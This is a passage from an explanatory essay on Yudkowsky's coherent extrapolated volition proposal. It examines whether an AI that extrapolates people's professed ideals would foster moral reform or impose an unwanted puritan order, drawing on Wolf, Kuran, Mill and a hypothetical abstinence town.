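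Yudkowsky left out a bill of rights for the same reason. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he guessed that people's volitions would add a bill of rights themselves. He also considered having a person, whom he called the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and either approve it or shut the project down, but he wasn't sure whether this check would be necessary or how to make it safe.

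Under the one protection that remains in the definition, the AI should count only the desires and parts of a personality that the person would want it to count, and it should settle this before asking what the person's volition is. Fred presumably wouldn't want his hatred to count. But if the AI asks him while he is reciting his principles, he might also disown his taste for gossip and strong drink, which he would miss. Critics and defenders of the proposal disagree about whether it would lead to a puritan world.

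Yudkowsky listed naughtiness and juvenile mischief among the things he valued in humanity, along with compassion and the wish to be better people. He hoped to preserve these traits, but his proposal gives mischief no special protection. Mischief survives if people would still want it after the improvements.

### The later account

Yudkowsky restated the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated page with a note added in 2023. In this version, people would know everything the AI knew and be able to consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. In the summary, these last conditions replace the phrase about being the people we wished we were.

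Self-knowledge can weaken a professed ideal as well as strengthen one. The page describes somebody who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. Like Fred, he has mistaken hostility for concern. But unlike Fred, who gives up his plan and keeps his moral rule, he would give up the rule he wanted to impose on everyone else.

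Self-control is harder to specify. A man can use it to stop drinking or to stop feeling guilty about drinking. Arbital leaves open which parts of the self should control which others, but one of its examples favors commitment over appetite. If a vegetarian would enjoy pepperoni pizza most, giving it to him is less helpful than respecting his vegetarianism. The example assumes that his commitment is sincere, so it settles the first Anna's case more easily than the second's.

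LessWrong presents a related theory of ethics, in which asking what is right means asking what we would conclude after such improvements. The theory distinguishes valid arguments from other things that change our minds. A high salary might change Polly's mind about oil companies, but it isn't an argument about them. The AI would have to predict what she would conclude from the science without the bias.

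The later account also covers disagreement in more detail. LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and keep options open elsewhere, not that the wishes will all agree. On Arbital he argues that a small group who strongly want to protect animals could prevail, because most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with such an AI. The sincere Annas might therefore get their way without help from the others. He now considers the proposal far too difficult for the first powerful AI anyone builds, and would start with one that carries out limited tasks.

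He also returns to the worry that most people might be selfish. Suppose 90 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want to be able to create artificial people and hurt them. In 2004 he thought it dangerous to adjust the procedure to prevent this, though he would have let the programmers start again a few times from a different base, such as an idealized human with a push toward altruism. On Arbital he suggests giving the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the extrapolated decision processes that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. A person who professes concern for others only to win approval would fail this test, because someone with unchecked power no longer needs approval. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

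## Useful pressure or alien puritanism: the dispute over extrapolating professed ideals

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on people's wish to be better than they are, but people often express that wish as rules they have never kept. An AI that took those rules seriously might bring about reforms that people have put off for generations, but it might also impose a strict moral order that hardly anybody wanted. Few writers have argued about this directly. Most of the useful arguments come from work on other subjects, such as advice-giving or the lives of saints, so applying them to Yudkowsky's proposal takes some inference.

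### The case for pressure

An AI that ignored what people say and went by what they do could avoid puritanism, but it would miss the ideals they profess. In the United States of 1800, it would have found that slaveholders wanted to keep their slaves and that most other citizens were content to let them. It would have missed that many of these people professed a principle that condemned slavery and that reformers later used against them. Yudkowsky thought later generations might be similarly horrified by practices such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

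People who insist on matching their words to their conduct can also talk themselves out of good ideals. One LessWrong contributor, in a post urging readers to be comfortable with hypocrisy, admitted to having ignored the question of animal rights because a meat-eater could not consistently grant animals any. Bergman makes a similar point with two invented people. Jane holds two bad beliefs that are consistent with each other, while Tim holds one of them and a good belief that contradicts it. Bergman would rather be Tim, who is at least half right. Pressing Tim to be consistent might only make him drop the good belief. Bergman doesn't discuss AI, but if Tim lives by the bad belief, an AI that learned his values from his behavior would not learn the good one.

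Demski (2018), in *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, noticed that he hesitated to advise anyone to get a driver's license because he didn't have one, though this had almost nothing to do with whether they should. He argues that the norm against hypocrisy assumes we are already perfect and leaves no room for people trying to improve. He compares hypocrisy to travel, since a traveler is not yet where he wants to be but wouldn't get there by staying home. If this is right, the gap between someone's words and her conduct may show which way she is heading, and an AI would need to know both what she says and what she does.

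After some argument with his readers, Demski conceded that hypocrisy about rules is worse than hypocrisy about advice, because it lets people make self-serving rules for others. One reader had pointed out that a person can win admiration by preaching a difficult virtue he doesn't practice, then plead weakness of will when asked why. Demski's concession matters for extrapolation because a puritan order would consist of rules for everyone.

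Sometimes people fail to act on an ideal because acting alone would achieve little. In *Reformative Hypocrisy*, Critch (2024) imagines a company that says nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence without regulation, builds it anyway, and campaigns for the regulation. He calls this reformative hypocrisy and thinks it can do more good than abstaining. He thinks worse of a company that says the same thing but dismisses regulation as hopeless, and worse still of one that calls for regulation while secretly undermining it. Although all three build the same technology, the campaigning company would welcome a rule that bound everyone, while the secretive one would dread it. Enforcing the professed ideal would give the campaigning company something it wants and can't get by itself.

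A future may also seem alien to us without being bad. Yudkowsky thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He is certain that something about our distant future would horrify us too, however well things go. If so, our disgust at a world built from our ideals wouldn't show that the AI had misunderstood them.

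However, many white Americans of 1800 also professed ideals that forbade interracial marriage. Reformers took the ideal of equality seriously and rejected the ideal of racial purity. An AI that strengthened every ideal people professed would have strengthened both of these.

### The case against taking people at their word

People sometimes profess an ideal because they don't expect anyone to enforce it. Mississippi kept its ban on liquor until 1966, more than thirty years after national Prohibition ended. From 1944 the state also collected a tax on the liquor that dealers sold illegally. In February 1966 sheriff's deputies raided a country-club ball in Jackson that the governor was attending, and within months the legislature let counties legalize liquor. An AI that had taken Mississippi's laws at their word in 1965 would have enforced a rule that its politicians abandoned once it threatened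 people like them. (Some of the support was sincere, and many counties stayed dry for decades.)

Others profess an ideal because they are afraid. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Havel's greengrocer, with his slogan in the window, is a clear case. When everyone hides his opinion, each person may overestimate how many of the others are sincere. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell so quickly. An AI that extrapolated ideals from the signs in Prague's shop windows would have promoted communism on behalf of shopkeepers who displayed the signs out of fear.

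Fear may also change what people believe they want. According to the theory of preference inversion, threats can make someone sincerely endorse a standard that works against her own interests. The theory's proponents start with animals that only hide a desire. The primatologist Frans de Waal described courting male chimpanzees that covered their erections with a hand when a dominant male appeared. People can find it hard to hide a desire reliably, so disowning it even in private may be safer. A girl who hears throughout childhood that sex is dirty may come to agree, and be distressed to find she still feels this way after she marries.

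Proponents of the theory add that ideals of this kind survive because most people break them. A society where everyone was celibate would have no next generation. The Shakers, an American sect that practiced celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today.

If the theory is right, Yudkowsky's AI has a serious problem. When it asks a frightened person what kind of person she wishes she were, her answer may describe what others once threatened her into wanting. But the theory makes it too easy to dismiss any ideal one dislikes. It judges people's interests roughly as one would judge a healthy animal's, and a nun may care more about other things. An origin in threats doesn't discredit an ideal, either. Most children learn not to hit people partly because adults punish them for it, and few want to start hitting people when they realize this. A better test is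 whether someone would keep the ideal if she understood where it came from and had nothing left to fear. The AI could in principle find this out, since it traced Fred's plan to kill Steve back to his hatred.

Some people who say they wish to reform may be deceiving themselves, as Hanson suspected, or just being polite. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, proposes a test for people who say they can't help what they do. If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun to his head, Caplan says, he was able to stop and preferred not to. In an online debate about this test, one critic of the idea of weakness of will said that when smokers talk about wanting to quit, they are performing a ritual that makes others judge them more kindly.

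Another participant replied by comparing a smoker with a jogger. If a gunman made both of them stop for a long time, the smoker would eventually lose his craving, thank the gunman and stay off cigarettes even in private, while the jogger would remain resentful and go back to jogging. Caplan's test treats them alike, although only the smoker wanted to change.

This is a good reply for smokers who really would be grateful. But gratitude is weaker evidence when the treatment may have produced it. An AI that could turn a cheerful drinker into a puritan could also expect the puritan to be grateful. Yudkowsky relies on a similar prediction when he says that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his old plan. The prediction is convincing in Fred's case because he believed, before anyone changed him, that hatred was a bad reason to kill.

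Some people's lapses are better than their ideals. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner. He means to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and decides that he will go to hell for it. Making Huck more like the person he wished he were, and changing nothing else, would strengthen his sense of duty to betray his friend. Yudkowsky would also have the AI imagine a Huck who knew more, and that Huck might reject the rule against helping slaves escape. But the AI first asks which of a person's desires he wants it to count. If it asked Huck before correcting his beliefs, he might tell it to leave out his sympathy for Jim.

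### Whether people want to be saints

People may not want to fulfill a moral ideal completely, even if they sincerely hold it and it is correct. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint finds his own happiness in other people's, while the Rational Saint has ordinary desires and sacrifices them to duty. If either spends all his time raising money for Oxfam, he has none left to read Victorian novels or play the oboe. Other pleasures conflict with sainthood more deeply. A saint should look for the best in people, so he can't be at ease with a sarcastic wit. He can't justify the labor that goes into a duck pâté when that labor could help someone. He might play golf to win over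 a rich donor, but he would have to regard his enjoyment of the game as a happy accident.

Wolf distinguishes the moral saint from an Olympic swimmer, who also gives up a great deal. She argues that the swimmer has one desire that is stronger than her others, while someone who wants to be as morally good as possible treats that desire as higher in rank than the rest, and so demotes them. When the Loving Saint cheerfully gives up his fishing trip, Wolf wonders how much he ever loved fishing.

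Wolf also grants that we dislike saints partly because they make us ashamed of ourselves, which is no criticism of the saint. But she argues that saints lack some good qualities, such as Groucho Marx's wit, that we are right to want. She concludes that moral ideals need not be the best personal ideals, and that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral".

Sainthood can produce its own kind of hypocrisy, in which a person pretends to be less virtuous than he is. Wolf imagines a utilitarian, who tries to create as much happiness as possible, hiding his high standards so that his friends can enjoy themselves. She finds it hypocritical and condescending if he fakes an interest in their amusements.

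Real saints may be better company than Wolf expects. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, says that saints such as Gandhi have offended people by being very truthful, which is not a bland trait, and that saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, looks at the life of an actual saint, the American doctor Paul Farmer, who treated poor patients in Haiti, and finds that it isn't so bad. These replies show that a saint's life can be good for the saint, but not that most people would want it. George Orwell, whom Wolf quotes, doubted that the average person is a failed saint and wrote that many people "genuinely do not wish to be saints".

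Orwell was writing about Gandhi, whom Yudkowsky uses to explain why people's wishes might agree. The hatreds of two hostile nations cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. Yudkowsky doesn't consider whether self-denial would add up too. It might, because people who condemn drinking and gambling all want others to stop, while drinkers and gamblers want many different things.

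Wolf's argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who asks what people would want and not what would be morally best. If people agreed with her after thinking it over, the people they wished they were would include wits, cooks and oboists. Her argument does count against an AI that takes "better" to mean only "morally better". Yudkowsky himself makes a related point against programmers who want to give an AI ten commandments. Suppose that the value someone places on an outcome x is the sum of many components,

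U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

and that the commandments cover only the first ten. The AI would then sacrifice the other 235 whenever this served the ten. He admits that human minds don't really work by adding up such functions, but the omission would matter anyway.

Commandments the AI collects from people's speeches have the same defect. Suppose a woman who preaches sobriety gains 10 from staying sober for an evening but loses 3 each in company, music, dancing and food. She is 2 worse off overall, but an AI that counted only what she preaches would record a gain of 10.

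Many ideals also have limits built into them. In *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, Buss (2022) describes our personal ideals as commitments to being good enough, for example as a mother or a citizen. A good enough daughter feels that she has to make some effort when her mother is ill. A good enough mother can see her son's wish for a new bicycle as a reason to buy it without feeling obliged to, because her ideal doesn't require her to do everything she could. An AI that took her ideal to its extreme would therefore be mistaken about what she is committed to, as would one that ignored it.

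### A town that professes abstinence

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, everyone drinks, but eighty say that nobody should ever touch alcohol. The other twenty drink openly. Of the eighty, twenty mean what they say but keep lapsing, forty say it because their neighbors do, and twenty want abstinence as an aim but not as a rule. The aim reminds this last group to drink less, but they would object if anyone took away the choice.

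| Group | Number | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, but lapse | 20 | To stop drinking |
| Follow the crowd | 40 | To fit in |
| Want an aim, not a rule | 20 | To drink less, by choice |
| Drink openly | 20 | To go on drinking |

An AI that counted what people professed, or that knew little about the town beyond its sermons and newspapers, would find that 80 percent of the town wanted total abstinence. One that looked only at conduct would find 100 drinkers and no wish to change. An AI that sorted people by their reasons would find that 20 percent wanted to give up drinking and another 20 percent wanted to drink less, and it could help these 40 people without closing any taverns.

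People can sincerely want to stop drinking without wanting to stop their neighbors from drinking. If half of the sincere twenty would leave other people alone, only ten people want a ban, an eighth of the number who seemed to. Some of those ten may want it because they keep lapsing whenever they pass a tavern. A woman may also want the taverns closed because her husband drinks his wages. She isn't a puritan, and the AI would have to count the harm to her whatever it thought of abstinence.

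The forty who follow the crowd are the hardest to predict. If everyone learned how few people were sincere, these forty might start drinking openly, and the town's official morality could collapse as suddenly as Kuran's theory suggests. But Yudkowsky also wants the AI to imagine people growing up farther together. If thirty of the forty came to believe what they had been saying, half the town would sincerely want to abstain.

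People who drink openly may also be conforming to their peers. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought other students were. People can feign a taste for a vice, so an AI that questioned the motives only of those who profess a virtue would be biased in favor of drinking.

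### Testing the safeguards

In the first version of his proposal, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which could favor prohibition. Suppose the AI needs 60 percent agreement to make something happen but only 15 percent to prevent it. If 20 percent of people sincerely believed in temperance, they could not get the AI to build a temperance hall, but if they all wanted a ban, they might get it to stop everyone from drinking.

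Yudkowsky meant the lower bar only for narrow prohibitions, but an AI could reach a total ban by narrow steps. A ban on gin or on beer alone leaves most possible futures open. If the AI considered one drink at a time, it might forbid them all without approving total abstinence. To avoid this, it would have to judge the bans together.

He also wanted strong disagreement to count against a proposal, which might let the open drinkers block the ban. But both groups would then be saying no, the abstainers to drinking and the drinkers to prohibition, so a preference for "no" can't be used to settle the dispute.

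One remedy would be to apply the lower bar only to what the AI itself does. A small minority could then stop it from closing the taverns or handing out free gin, but could not use it to stop their neighbors from drinking. Yudkowsky's rule was wider, since his AI would also stop people from destroying cheesecakes. The narrower rule would protect drinkers, but it might also have kept the AI from abolishing slavery in 1800. Abolition may have had too little support then to clear the higher bar, which a ban on murder would clear easily because nearly everyone agrees with it.

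Distinguishing harm to others from harm to oneself would help. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and he used this principle against campaigners who wanted to ban alcohol. They claimed that the liquor trade violated their social rights. Mill thought this idea monstrous, because almost anything one's neighbors do could violate such rights. An AI that adopted his principle would still have to decide which harms count, but it would have to identify harm to someone other than the drinker before it closed a tavern.

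Yudkowsky gives extra weight to warnings from distant future selves, which may favor puritans, since their demands are mostly warnings. In the extrapolation he describes, an AI asks what a wiser version of someone would consider wise. It can then ask that wiser version the same question, keeping track of how far each version has moved from the real person. If each version were a little more austere than the last, successive versions might condemn wine, then coffee and then cake. The growing distance would weaken a command to take up prayer much more than a warning about cake.

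Another protection would be to extrapolate each person's wishes separately and let everyone have his own. Yudkowsky considered this because critics feared a tyranny of the extrapolated majority. He preferred to start with humanity as a whole, since people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. He also worried about infants, whose own wishes at six months might not include becoming adults. Starting with everyone doesn't have to end in coercion. In the sorted town, ten people want a ban, forty mainly want to fit in, and fifty would leave drinking to individuals, so their combined wish might well be to let each person decide.

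If the AI got this wrong, the Last Judge could still look at the predicted outcome and reject it. Yudkowsky says programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded for this role. But a judge from the abstinence town might hesitate to reject a dry future if her neighbors would learn of her decision. Mill wanted voters to cast their votes publicly, but publicity in this case would encourage the pretense that the judge is supposed to see through.

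### When the slack is gone

Most moral ideals leave some slack, so people can profess them without fully meeting them. The Week's *Stop calling Kim Davis a hypocrite*, about a Kentucky clerk who refused marriage licenses to same-sex couples, observes that many religious and philosophical moralities depend on this slack. They set an end for people to pursue and presume that people will frequently fall short of it, a failure that Christianity explains through the idea of sin. Hypocrisy can be part of the slack, and The MIT Press Reader's *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* argues that it often allows compromises that leave us better off overall. The abstinence town has such a compromise if its taverns are discreet and its citizens don't ask who goes there.

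A sufficiently powerful AI could make people live as they say they should, but that would give them a reason to profess less. Suppose Clara goes without a drink two evenings a week but says she should do so all seven. If her ideal leads her to close a fifth of the remaining gap each year, she will have 3 dry evenings a week after one year, 3.8 after two and about 4.4 after three. If an AI were about to enforce whatever she professed, she might profess only the three evenings she was ready for. She would reach three immediately, but after two years she would have fewer dry evenings than if her ideal of seven had been left unenforced.

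This calculation assumes that unmet ideals improve conduct. If Clara's ideal has no effect, she will stay at two evenings without enforcement, and enforcement would add one. The argument for slack is therefore no stronger than the developmental claim, at least when the aim is better conduct.

An AI that could read Clara's mind would not need to rely on what she professed. But if she knew the AI was coming, she might sincerely lower her standards, as Bergman's John did when he decided there was nothing wrong with his eggs. Yudkowsky said he would like his own choices to affect the extrapolation, but not in any way that tempted him to manipulate his vote.

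The AI could also remove the slack by curing Clara's craving. She would then stay dry all seven evenings and, having met her ideal, no longer feel pressure from it. This gives her what she wanted if she is one of the sincere twenty, but if she wanted abstinence only as an aim, she has lost the choice and perhaps an effort she valued. The blog post *on hypocrisy* (2007) recommends a passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* in which neo-Victorian gentlemen defend hypocrisy, and one of them says that the struggle between our impulses and our moral code is what makes us human.

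This idea is more attractive when the person who struggles also bears the consequences of his lapses. A slave gained nothing from his master's struggle with conscience and would have been glad if someone had ended it. Slack is therefore easier to defend for an ideal like temperance than for one like equality, although a drinker's lapses may also harm his family.

Yudkowsky hoped the AI would give humanity emergency first aid and time to grow up, without deciding everyone's future. He didn't want it to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thought they should work out their own philosophies. He expected people to take over by voting directly once their decisions no longer conflicted so much with what they would want on reflection. If the townspeople then voted on alcohol by a show of hands, the forty who follow the crowd might still vote for abstinence.
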